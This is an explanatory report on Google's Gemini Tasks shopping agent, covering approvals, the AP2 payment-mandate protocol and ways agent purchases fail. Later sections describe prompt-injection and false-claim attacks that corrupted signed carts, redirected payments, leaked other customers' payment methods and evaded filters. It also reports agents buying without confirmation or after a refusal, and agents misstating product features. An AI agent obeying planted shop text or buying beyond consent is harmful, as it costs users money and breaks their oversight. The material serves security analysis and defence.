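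*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) examined the permission screens that Android then displayed before a user installed an app. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and just 3 percent of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People should do better with purchases, because a charger is easier to understand than a technical permission, but the low attention figure suggests that some may still confirm a purchase without checking the details.

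People seem to pay less attention to a repeated warning very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and kept falling with further repetitions. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

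But people don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design and context make a large difference. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked through only a third of the certificate warnings.

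None of these studies tested people approving purchases by an AI agent. Users may be more careful when money is involved, and a $400 total is hard to miss, but they could much more easily overlook a wrong wattage, particularly after approving several steps. Under Google's October procedure, one errand could involve permission to connect Chrome, approval of the browsing plan, permission to sign in and finally approval of the purchase. The purchase has the most at stake, and the user reaches it after already approving three other requests.

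Other payment companies have made different choices about how often to interrupt the user. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet in which users can review and approve each spending request from an agent. Robinhood offers notifications only when an agent's purchase exceeds an amount the customer has chosen. Users may read messages more carefully when there are fewer of them, but a notification sent after a purchase doesn't stop it, so it is a weaker control than a confirmation that someone actually reads. For Tasks, a sensible compromise might be to drop some of the early requests and make the final one look different, with the exact product and full total in large type.

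### Changing settings and disconnecting

Users can adjust task settings, disconnect apps and delete their chat history at any time, according to Newsroom America. These controls are in several places, and some stop less than users might expect from their names. The table below combines the October help page with two Google pages about Gemini in desktop Chrome, *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* and *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Some labels may have changed since Google dropped the name Spark.

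| What the user wants to stop | Where to do it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A task in progress | "Stop" in the task's text box | "Stop" in Chrome's side panel only ends browsing there, and Gemini may continue another way |
| Browsing in Chrome | Chrome settings, "AI innovations", "Gemini in Chrome", then turn off "Let Gemini browse for you" | Gemini may still have its remote browser |
| Automatic sign-in to a shop | Google Password Manager settings, "Gemini can sign in for you", then delete the site | The remote browser may have saved an earlier sign-in |
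| Access to a connected app | In Gemini in Chrome, "Settings & help", "Personal Intelligence", "Connected Apps" | Gemini may still have access to other apps |
| All tasks and schedules | In the Gemini web app, "Settings & help", "Gemini Spark Settings", then "Turn off" | Google pauses schedules and does not delete them |

The difference between the two "Stop" buttons matters most during a purchase. The button in the task's text box cancels the task. Someone who sees Gemini heading for the wrong checkout in Chrome may instead click the nearest "Stop" button, thinking it does the same. Google says Gemini may then find another way to continue, possibly in the remote browser.

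None of these settings clearly turns off payments alone. Removing the card from the Google Account should stop Gemini from using it through Google Pay, but the user couldn't use it for other Google Pay purchases either, and a card saved with a merchant would still work there. Deleting the chat doesn't cancel an order. Users can see what Gemini has already bought on the Agents page in Google Wallet. Rao and AssembleDebug found this page in the web version two days after the launch (*Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, 2026).

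Turning off the whole feature deletes the data in the remote browser, including saved sign-ins. If the user turns it on again, Gemini automatically resumes paused tasks and schedules. Anyone who turned it off because of an unwanted purchase should check the list of schedules soon after turning it back on, in case that order is still scheduled.

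## How the permission is signed and checked

When a user sets a $40 cap and approves a purchase, Google has a record of both, but the shop and the bank don't, so they have to take Google's word that the user wanted the purchase. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give them something they can check. AP2 consists mostly of signed digital records, called mandates, and rules about who has to verify them.

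Google announced AP2 in September 2025. CMSWire's *Google pushes standards for agentic AI commerce with AP2* described an "intent mandate" for the user's request and limits, and a "cart mandate" for the final items and price. Version 0.2, which appears to be the latest, reorganized these into a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, and added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google plans to add the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the standard for exchanging orders, to Gemini. The August 2026 edition of UCP still builds on AP2 version 0.2.

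### The five roles

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product, puts the order together and carries out the purchase. In Tasks this is Gemini.
- The **credential provider** looks after the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase. Google Pay is the obvious candidate.
- The **merchant** sets out the order and checks that the agent may buy those items.
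- The **merchant's payment processor** checks that the payment belongs to that order, and then processes it.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent proposes.

One company can fill several roles. In a Gemini purchase, Google could be the shopping agent, the credential provider and the trusted surface, so the company that built the agent would also do much of the checking.

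The trusted surface must not run on a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes planted text for an instruction, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. If a model controlled the approval screen, a malicious web page might get it to display a $38 charger while it prepared a mandate for a $380 order. An ordinary program avoids this because it displays whatever is in the mandate and ignores any instructions in the text.

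The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use language models for other work, but they must check mandates with ordinary code.

### Two mandates and a hash

The merchant signs the final order before anyone approves the purchase. In the documentation's sample, the signed order lists the product, the price, the shipping method and "30-day returns". The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, contains this order and gives the agent permission to buy it.

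The payment mandate names the shop, the amount and the card. For the $37.89 charger in the earlier examples, it would give the amount as 3789 cents. The mandate goes to the credential provider and the processor, and sometimes to the card network. It does not list the goods, so these companies don't need to learn what the user bought.

A hash connects the two mandates. A program calculates this short string of characters from the signed order, and changing even one digit of the order produces a different string. The payment mandate includes the hash as its transaction ID. A thief who stole the payment mandate for the charger could not attach it to an order for a phone, because the hashes would not match.

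A hash can leak information if someone can guess what went into it. For example, a payment company could hash a shop's likely orders and look for a match. To prevent this, the specification requires a type of signature with a random element. Elsewhere, the documentation accepts any signature as long as the order contains enough unpredictable data. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* points out this inconsistency, which AP2's developers are trying to resolve.

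After the purchase succeeds or fails, the merchant returns a signed checkout receipt and the processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the result and the hash of the corresponding mandate.

### One order with the user present

In AP2's "human present" mode, the user approves the final cart. The charger order would go as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. Gemini puts a 65-watt charger in the cart. The merchant signs an order for $34.99 plus $2.90 in tax.
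2. Gemini asks the credential provider which cards are available and selects one.
3. Gemini drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs the mandates. They are closed mandates, meaning that they fix one cart and one payment.
5. Gemini sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and releases a payment token. The card network may also check the mandate before it supplies the token.
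6. Gemini sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the signature and confirms that the order still matches the current cart.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this payment mandate and this order, and submits the charge.
8. The merchant and the processor send their receipts.

The issuer then approves or declines the charge as it would any other. It can still ask for a one-time code, which the user must enter on a trusted surface rather than through the agent.

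This mode handles price changes after approval well. If the total rises to $38.50, the merchant's new order has a new hash, so the old checkout mandate fails at step 6. The user has to approve again, even though $38.50 is below the $40 cap.

### The same order with the user absent

Now suppose the user wants the charger only if the total falls to $40 or less, and doesn't want to stay until it does. AP2 calls this "human not present". Gemini first has to restate the purchase request as it interpreted it. It then drafts open mandates, which set limits for a future purchase, and the user approves them on the trusted surface before leaving.

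The open mandates would list the acceptable chargers, the shop and a maximum of 4000 cents. They also contain an expiry time and the agent's public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the agent's signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce it. A thief who copied the open mandates therefore couldn't use them without that private key.

When the price falls, the merchant signs an order for $37.89. Gemini drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key, without asking the user. It sends the open and closed mandates together so that the other parties can compare the purchase with the limits. The credential provider checks the payment against its limits before releasing a token. The card network also checks the payment against those limits if it takes part. The merchant checks the items and the shop, and the processor checks that all the records belong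 to the same order.

A merchant that doubts it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm. The documentation gives the example of a request that doesn't name a specific product.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job. In its sample order, for a $199 sneaker with a $200 maximum, the permission lasts one hour. An hour would be enough for concert tickets that go on sale at noon, but someone waiting for a charger to get cheaper might need a week or more, and the permission would remain usable throughout. The documentation therefore advises the agent's developer to let users see and manage their active mandates. The Agents page in Google Wallet would be a natural place for that list.

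The agent could also use one open mandate twice. It must not try a second order unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. The credential provider, network and processor "may" reject overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to. If the agent broke the rule and none of them rejected the second purchase, a $40 permission could pay for two chargers.

### The limits a mandate can contain

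Version 0.2 defines ten types of limit, which it calls constraints. The merchant checks the two in the checkout mandate. The credential provider checks the eight in the payment mandate, as does the network where it takes part.

| Constraint | Mandate | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The shops where the agent may order |
| Line items | Checkout | The acceptable products and their quantities |
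| Amount range | Payment | The highest and, optionally, lowest amount of a payment |
| Budget | Payment | The total of repeated payments |
| Agent recurrence | Payment | How often the agent may reuse the mandate |
| Allowed payees | Payment | Who may receive the money |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The cards or accounts the agent may use |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Payment | The companies that may start a payment on the user's behalf |
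| Execution date | Payment | When the payment may take place |
| Reference | Payment | The open checkout mandate that the payment must belong to |

A spending cap could use the amount range, which would limit each purchase, or a budget combined with monthly recurrence, which would be closer to a monthly allowance. AP2 supports both readings of Google's cap, so the protocol alone doesn't show which one Google chose.

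None of the ten constraints covers wattage. None covers brand either, despite Google's presentation in May. The agent's language model would have to turn "a 65-watt charger" into a list of product IDs, and the protocol would then hold the agent to that list. If the list included a 20-watt charger and the user approved it, every later check would pass.

A poorly designed screen could make such a mistake hard to see. In AP2's sneaker order, the open mandate gives the product's title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size, women's 9, appears only in the product ID. If the trusted surface displayed only the title, the user could approve the wrong size without seeing it.

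Developers can define new constraints, including one for wattage. But a company that receives a constraint it doesn't recognize must treat the check as failed, so a new constraint is useful only once enough merchants support it.

AP2 also has no constraint for terms of sale, although the signed order can include a return policy. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a separate open standard that records the terms an agent accepts and holds riskier choices until a person approves them.

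The specification defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside the definition uses 100.50. The full sample mandate correctly uses 20000 for $200. A developer who copied the short example could set a cap a hundred times too high or too low.

### A check that fails

Suppose the merchant adds $5.99 for shipping, which brings the total to $43.88. The user is away, and the open payment mandate allows at most $40. Gemini drafts a closed mandate for 4388 cents and sends both mandates to the credential provider. The amount exceeds the 4000-cent limit, so the provider returns a receipt with an error instead of releasing the token the merchant needs to charge the card.

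Even if a malicious page convinced Gemini that the cap was $50, the credential provider would still take the limit from the signed mandate. If Gemini wrote 3789 in the closed mandate but ordered the $43.88 basket, the credential provider would not notice, because it doesn't see the basket. The processor should reject the charge, because the permission covers only $37.89.

An `invalid_mandate` error ends the attempt. If the error is `unresolved_constraint`, the merchant or credential provider can bring the user back to approve the final order, so the user might see a message about the $5.99 and have a chance to accept it. The definitions of the two errors overlap, and a total above the limit could plausibly fall under either, so two companies that both follow the specification might treat the same $3.88 differently.

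The check on the goods is weaker than the check on the amount. If Gemini orders a charger that is not on the list, only the merchant can compare the item with the mandate, and the merchant wants to make the sale. But a merchant that skipped the check would take a risk, because anyone who examined the records later would see the mismatch.

### Who signs for the user

A mandate needs a signature that the merchant and the payment companies trust, and AP2 allows two ways of getting one.

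In the first, a bank or card network issues the user a digital credential, which the user keeps in a wallet app or something similar. The app shows the mandate, the user approves it, and the app signs it with the credential's key. The merchant relies on the credential's issuer and doesn't need to trust the agent's maker. The signature is fairly strong evidence that someone unlocked the app and approved the mandate, but it doesn't show that they read the screen.

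In the second model, the merchant keeps a list of agent providers whose signatures it accepts. If Google were on the list, it would show the user the approval screen and then sign the mandate on its own server. UCP describes this model by saying, "The business trusts the platform's signature implies user consent."

Such a signature proves that the mandate came from Google and that nobody has altered it since. By signing, Google also states that the user consented, but the signature would look the same if a bug in Google's software had recorded an approval that never took place, or if somebody else had been using the account. AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key away from the agent, so Gemini should not be able to sign on its own even if it has been deceived, but the merchant can't see whether Google has followed this rule.

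Whether the user or Google signed matters mainly when the user denies approving a purchase and Google's system holds the only evidence of what happened. The documentation suggests that a card network could consult the "user-signed" checkout mandate in a dispute. If Google signed on the user's behalf, calling the mandate "user-signed" overstates the user's role.

The second model is practical because users don't have to obtain a special credential first, and a merchant can support it by trusting a few large providers. AP2's sample mandates carry an agent provider's signature.

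### What is known about Gemini Tasks

Google has not said publicly which mode Gemini Tasks uses or who signs the mandates. Gemini's pause before "Buy" fits the human-present mode. The cap might be part of an open mandate, but Google could just as well enforce it in its own software. The launch description in Newsroom America doesn't mention a credential from the user's bank, so the most likely arrangement is that the user approves the final cart and Google signs, though this is a guess from thin evidence.

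It is also unclear how much of AP2 a Tasks purchase uses. The checkout mandate depends on an order signed by the merchant, which an ordinary web shop doesn't produce. If Gemini buys through the shop's normal pages, there is no signed order for the hash to refer to, and the merchant probably doesn't check a mandate. Google might then use AP2 only for the payment, with the card networks.

UCP could fill this gap. It covers the whole purchase, from the cart to order updates, and AP2 is an optional extension for proving permission. When a merchant and an agent's platform both support the extension, the merchant must sign every version of the order, and the platform must verify the signature before showing the order to the user. The merchant must also refuse to complete a purchase without a checkout mandate. Neither side can switch to an unprotected checkout partway through, so an attacker can't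 avoid the checks by pretending that one side doesn't support them.

Adding UCP to Gemini won't necessarily mean that every purchase has a signed cart. AP2's documentation says merchants can add AP2 to UCP if they plan to support purchases made in the user's absence. This implies that some UCP purchases will go ahead without AP2. Until Google explains more, users can't assume that a signed record of their cart exists, but they can keep their own screenshot of the confirmation as a crude substitute.

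### The records in a dispute

Suppose a user receives a 20-watt charger. If the signed order lists a 65-watt model, the merchant sent the wrong item and the user has strong evidence of the mistake. If the user approved an order for the 20-watt model, the same records support the merchant's case.

To use the records as evidence, an investigator repeats the original checks by verifying both mandates, recalculating the hash of the order, and confirming that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, then under the specification, the records count as evidence of what the user and each other party saw.

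The main criticism of AP2 is that version 0.2 leaves "outside the scope" how anyone uses the records to settle a dispute, how long companies must keep them, and how someone else can obtain them. The shopping agent and the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate. The agent, credential provider, network and processor may be able to supply the payment mandate. The issuer, the bank the customer will call, is not listed as a source of either mandate. AP2's developers acknowledge that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but they have not specified one.

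Storage matters because an order can't be recovered from a hash. If the merchant and Google have both deleted the checkout mandate, the payment mandate still proves that the user or Google approved $37.89 for a particular shop, but not what the money was for.

Leaving liability out of the protocol is defensible, because who bears a loss depends on law and on the card networks' rules. The developers say they aim to supply evidence that helps the networks set those rules. PayPal, which supports AP2, argues that signed records will keep accountability with real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the issuer, rather than with the agent. Its examples don't include the company behind the agent. The specification's lack of a minimum period for keeping the records is harder to defend, since their main purpose is to serve as evidence later.

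### The shirt nobody asked the agent to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the user set.

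Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, traces the problem to standing permissions. The user may have connected the shop account weeks earlier, and that connection still allows purchases. The retailer sees valid access and completes the sale, but the agent's provider never shares the restriction on this particular task.

Luitel's remedy has five parts:

- a signed link between the user's account, the agent and the task
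- limits for that task alone
- a reference number that appears in every company's records
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later changes

The retailer would receive a rule that prohibits buying and would stop the order at checkout. The user would get a plain-language receipt explaining why. Luitel says AP2 meets some of these requirements but doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it.

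How much AP2 would help with the shirt depends on how the agent paid. If the purchase had to go through AP2, the agent would need a mandate signed by the user. The user signed none, so the credential provider should refuse to release a token and the order should fail.

If the agent instead used a card saved in the shop account, AP2 would not be involved. The user would prove little by pointing out that no mandate exists, since ordinary purchases have no mandate either.

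In a third case, which is worse for the user, the agent presents the shirt for approval and the user taps the button without reading, thinking it only saves the search result. The mandate would then prove that the user approved a shirt for $28. It would not include the original instruction not to buy, because version 0.2 has no field for the user's own words and no way to record a prohibition. That instruction would exist only in the Gemini conversation, which the user can delete. Under the trusted-provider model, the records would look much the same if Google's software had wrongly registered an approval.

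People tell assistants a lot that shops don't need to know, which is a good reason to keep conversations out of payment records. Under Luitel's proposal, the provider keeps the original request and shares only the limits it derived from it. If the two conflict, an investigator can compare them. This still relies on the provider to preserve evidence that may count against it, so binding record-keeping rules matter. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

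### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Google is handing ownership of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association best known for passkeys, and no longer plans to develop the core specification by itself. *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, which Google published alongside version 0.2, says the move is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform and speed up adoption. A competitor or a bank may well be more willing to adopt a standard that Google doesn't control. Two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, will continue the work.

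The donation also includes Verifiable Intent, which Google developed with Mastercard. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorized, and says it is compatible with AP2. Both use signed records to connect a user's permission with an agent's purchase, but AP2 also assigns the roles and checks around those records. Having both in one organization should make it easier to avoid competing formats, though Google's announcement doesn't explain how they will fit together. Newsroom America's account of the November launch mentions only AP2, so it is uncertain whether a Tasks purchase made with a Mastercard creates a Verifiable Intent record.

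Neither is a finished industry standard. Dock, which sells tools for issuing mandates, advises developers in *Truvera enables AP2 mandate issuance* to treat version 0.2 as a baseline for testing. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry must still establish open standards for proving that a person authorized an agent's purchase and set its limits.

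According to McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026), FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see the European Union's planned digital identity wallets as part of the foundation for agent purchases. An independent wallet of this kind could sign mandates under AP2's first model, so a merchant would not have to rely on the agent's provider for proof of consent.

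A separate card industry effort may help issuers get the evidence they lack. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorized. If the industry adopts it, a bank handling a complaint about a charger could look up the user's limits without first asking Google or the shop.

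## How agent purchases go wrong

Six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and NatWest, warned about shopping agents in September. They reported that consumers fear an agent may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and are unsure who would help them afterwards. Customers were still keen to try the agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

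These fears are about several different failures, and a safeguard that stops one may not stop another. The last column of the table applies only if the purchase uses AP2's mandates in full, which Google has not confirmed for Tasks.

| Failure | How the user notices | Spending cap | Confirmation | Payment token | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The item isn't what the user meant | Only if it costs too much | Yes, if the user reads the details | No | No, it records the misreading |
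| Wrong item or quantity | The order differs from the request | Only if it costs too much | Yes, if the screen shows model and quantity | No | Only if it lists the right products and quantities |
| Duplicate order | Two receipts or charges | Only if it adds purchases together | Yes, if Gemini asks again | No | Usually, but less surely when the user is away |
| Unwanted subscription | Another charge weeks later | Rarely | Yes, if the screen shows the renewal | No | Probably not |
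| Steered choice | Often not at all | Only if it is tight | Only if the user compares prices | No | No |
| Fraudulent shop | Nothing arrives, or a fake does | Limits the loss | Only if the user spots the shop | Protects only the card number | Only if it names trusted shops |
| Prompt injection | An odd item, price or seller, or nothing | Stops some overcharges | Yes, if the change is visible | No | Stops some changes, if the user set limits |

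The token does little in any row because it protects only the card number, which nobody steals in most of these failures.

### Misread requests and wrong items

Gemini may misread a request, for example by taking "a charger" to mean a phone charger when the user wants one for a laptop. It may also understand the request but choose a 20-watt model that is too weak for the laptop. In both cases the user gets a charger they can't use, and may have to look through the task's history to find out what went wrong.

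*Shopping Companion* (2026) analyzed 69 shopping runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 failed. In 27 of them (39 percent), the agent stated product features that it had not confirmed, typically because it had inferred them from the product's title. For example, an agent could assume that a listing called "Charger for 65W laptops" sells a 65-watt charger, when it may well sell a 45-watt one. In seven other runs, the agent made up a preference for the user. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into categories.

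Sometimes the shop's page is at fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which describes a benchmark for merchants' websites, notes that an agent may be able to read a page that lacks the facts it needs. If the page doesn't give the wattage, a careful agent has to ask the user or try another shop. The paper adds that a later dispute can depend on what the agent was shown, which is a good reason for the user to save the product page along with the confirmation.

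An agent can also be good at finding products and still buy too many. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compared agents' final carts with the carts they should have produced. The agents got the cart exactly right in 30 to 57 percent of trials. Qwen3.5-35B found the most correct items, 85 percent, but about a tenth of what it put in the cart didn't belong there. These were models that anyone can download, and their success rates are a poor guide to Gemini 4 Hydrogen's.

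Gemini itself draws up the mandate's list of acceptable products, so the customer's confirmation is the main protection against both mistakes. Agents don't always wait for it. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet shopped for simulated customers, and nearly 80 percent of its errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly refused. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the agent bought something without permission, and the model is now old. The result still suggests that ordinary software should require confirmation before a purchase, because a model that is too hasty to check the product may also fail to ask the customer.

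Misread requests are also hard to prove afterwards, since AP2's records leave out the user's own words. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks asked for an auditable record of what the customer told the agent to do.

### Duplicate orders and unwanted subscriptions

A slow checkout page can lead to a duplicate order. If Gemini clicks "Buy" on a charger and the next page fails to load, it can't tell whether the shop took the order. If it tries again, the user may get two chargers. Users can also cause a duplicate, for instance by taking over a task and clicking "Buy" when Gemini has already placed the order.

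The token's one-time code should stop a merchant from charging the same payment twice, but a second order gets a new code. If the user is present, AP2 requires a new approval for that order. A user who has just seen an error message may approve the second order, thinking the first attempt failed. Checking for a receipt or a pending charge first is safer.

The risk is greater when the user is away. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) require that a closed mandate authorize only one payment and that an open one cover several purchases only if its limits allow this. This is stricter than the specification, which makes the check for overlapping purchases optional. They scored the risk of mandate reuse as medium, at 6.3 out of 10 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several agents that could use the same permission at once.

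Gemini might sign a user up for an unwanted subscription by accepting a free trial to get a discount, or by leaving a box for monthly deliveries ticked because it lowers the price. The user usually notices when the second charge appears. Since renewals don't go through the agent, the best chance of stopping a subscription is a confirmation screen that shows the renewal price and date. The 2026 experiments mostly tested which products agents choose, so they give little idea of how common this failure is.

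### Choices steered by ranking and sales copy

An agent can follow the request exactly and still make a poor choice. Suppose the user asks for a 65-watt charger and gets one for $49, when an equally good one was available for $35. Nothing about the order looks wrong, so the user may never find out.

A shop's presentation can influence what agents buy. In the 2025 study *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels of products in a mock store where AI agents shopped. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored products in the top row. They also tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose ones the store endorsed.

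Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. It tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that agents tended strongly to accept the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attempts to manipulate it, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to the attacker under the strongest prompt injection.

Newer models are not reliably better at resisting false claims by merchants. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what happens when a merchant adds a false claim to a product description, such as that a cheaper rival is no longer available, without including any instruction to the agent. The claim led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to recommend the more expensive product in 73 percent of 90 scenarios, compared with 23 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.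 The other Google models fell between these two, and the larger Pro models did no better than many of the small ones. GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41 percent of scenarios.

Claude Opus 5 did so in only about 1 percent. It tended to check the claim with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend an unfamiliar expensive brand, as a sensible human shopper would. The weakness is therefore not inherent in AI agents, but a user can't tell whether a model has it from the model's price or general ability.

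Louck and colleagues also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant, which then ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by default. They asked it to recommend one of two products on a web page. Without a false claim, it never chose the more expensive product in 12 trials. With four differently worded claims, it chose that product in 7, 11, 12 and 12 of 12 trials. When they pasted the strongest claim directly into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. Google's protection seems to have worked on text from the user but not on text from a shop, where false sales claims would normally come from.

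A more expensive version of the assistant followed the strongest claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one refusal, it correctly identified the text as a test of whether it could be manipulated. The samples are small, the assistant only made recommendations, and Tasks now runs on a newer model. But the difference from the clean page is too large to be due to chance, and a poor recommendation in Tasks could lead directly to a purchase.

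Mandates don't help much here, because the cart contains a real product at its advertised price. Louck and colleagues built extra checks for AP2 that compare the cart with the shop's listing, but all 68 manipulated carts they examined passed. They then tried a rule that the agent must ask the user before choosing anything more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request, and this flagged all 68 carts.

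The rule also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product where the user had not stated a budget, but none of the eight where the user had. A tight spending cap could therefore also spare the user unnecessary questions. Google could get much of the same protection by showing the cheapest suitable alternative on the confirmation screen.

### Fraudulent shops

A fraudulent shop takes the money and sends nothing or a counterfeit. An agent that searches widely for the lowest price is likely to come across more of these shops than someone who sticks to familiar stores, and their unusually low prices make their offers look like good matches for the request.

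In their report, the banks warned about agents that ask customers for card details and enter them directly into websites, and about agents that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protections. Neither a token nor a spending cap stops these payments. A user who pays by bank transfer loses both the token and the usual card protections, so it is best to abandon the purchase if a shop asks for one.

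A mandate that lists trusted shops should block a payment to an unknown one, but this works less well on a marketplace that uses one AP2 identity for many sellers. Aviv and colleagues explain that the user may approve a purchase from the marketplace while a smaller seller, whose identity the user never sees, supplies the item. Users should therefore look for the seller's name on the confirmation screen as well as the marketplace's.

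### Prompt injection in purchases

A prompt injection, unlike a false sales claim, gives the agent an instruction, such as to choose a certain product or pay a different seller. A language model reads the user's request and the shop's page as one body of text, and may not distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. The attacker only needs to write text that the agent will read, and doesn't need the user's password or card. That text could also arrive by email. Google warns that attackers hide malicious prompts in legitimate-looking messages, which a user might forward to Gemini.

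Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, were among the first to attack a shopping agent built on AP2. Their agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was always asked to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. With ordinary product descriptions, it ranked the shoes sensibly in all ten trials. When they planted an instruction in one description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them this choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The study is small, but there is little doubt about the effect.

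In another ten trials, the attacker was a user who tried to get at other customers' data. The agent exposed it twice.

Louck and colleagues repeated and extended this work on Google's sample code for AP2 version 0.2, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Instructions planted by a merchant corrupted the signed cart in 56 percent of 50 scenarios, for example by adding an item or changing a price. Every signature on those carts was still valid. In 90 percent of another 50 scenarios, the agent looked up a different customer's payment methods.

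The researchers reworded the attacks over three rounds, which raised the success rate from 14 to 56 percent for the carts and from 32 to 90 percent for the payment methods. An attacker who took less care with the wording would succeed less often than the final figures suggest, though further revision might raise the rates.

The leak of other customers' payment methods is probably the weakest evidence about Google Pay. The researchers used fictional customers and sample code, and a simple check that the request matched the signed-in user would have prevented the leak. Google accepted their report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it, but the sample code still had the problem when the researchers published.

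The corrupted carts bear more directly on Tasks, because AP2 has limits that could stop some of them. The sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits at all. Its counterpart for purchases in the user's absence sets a maximum amount and a list of approved payees. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to corrupted purchases from 27 models:

- The list of payees stopped all 634 payments that the attack had redirected to another seller.
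- A maximum equal to the advertised price stopped all 534 inflated charges.
- Neither limit stopped the 597 unrequested add-ons, because the total had not changed.

AP2's limit on products should rule out add-ons, but only the merchant checks it. In these attacks the merchant is the attacker, so the user would have to notice the extra item on the confirmation screen.

Aviv and colleagues cataloged 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, rated eight high and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They had to build their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed at the time. One of the high-rated threats, scored 7.2 out of 10, is manipulating what an agent reads before anyone signs a mandate. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, which agrees with both sets of experiments.

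### How Google defends Gemini

Google runs each user's tasks on a virtual machine that it never shares with other users, according to Newsroom America. Google describes the machine as "hardware-isolated", meaning that the processor helps keep it separate from others. If a malicious page takes control of the browser, this isolation should keep the attacker away from other customers and from the user's own computer. It doesn't prevent a bad purchase, because Gemini has to be able to buy things from inside the machine. It also doesn't offer the same protection when Gemini works in the user's own Chrome browser.

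Filters look for injected instructions in what Gemini reads. They help against crude attacks, but a skilled attacker can rephrase an instruction until it passes. When Louck and colleagues tested this on their own filter, rewritten instructions for corrupting the cart got past it 79 percent of the time. Google's filters may well be better, but a false claim about stock contains no instruction for them to detect.

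Google Safe Browsing, the service behind Chrome's warnings about dangerous sites, helps Gemini avoid known malicious pages. Google has also described using it to find suspicious links that an injected instruction might produce. Safe Browsing is probably Google's most useful defense against fraudulent shops, though it may not have flagged a new one yet.

Google's red teams regularly test the virtual machine by attacking it. Google also uses automated attacks to train its models. Google DeepMind (2025) described generating realistic injections and training Gemini to ignore them and follow the user's request. It reported that this significantly lowered the attacks' success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. The training focused on attempts to obtain sensitive information, so it may have done less to protect product choices. The later results with false claims are consistent with that.

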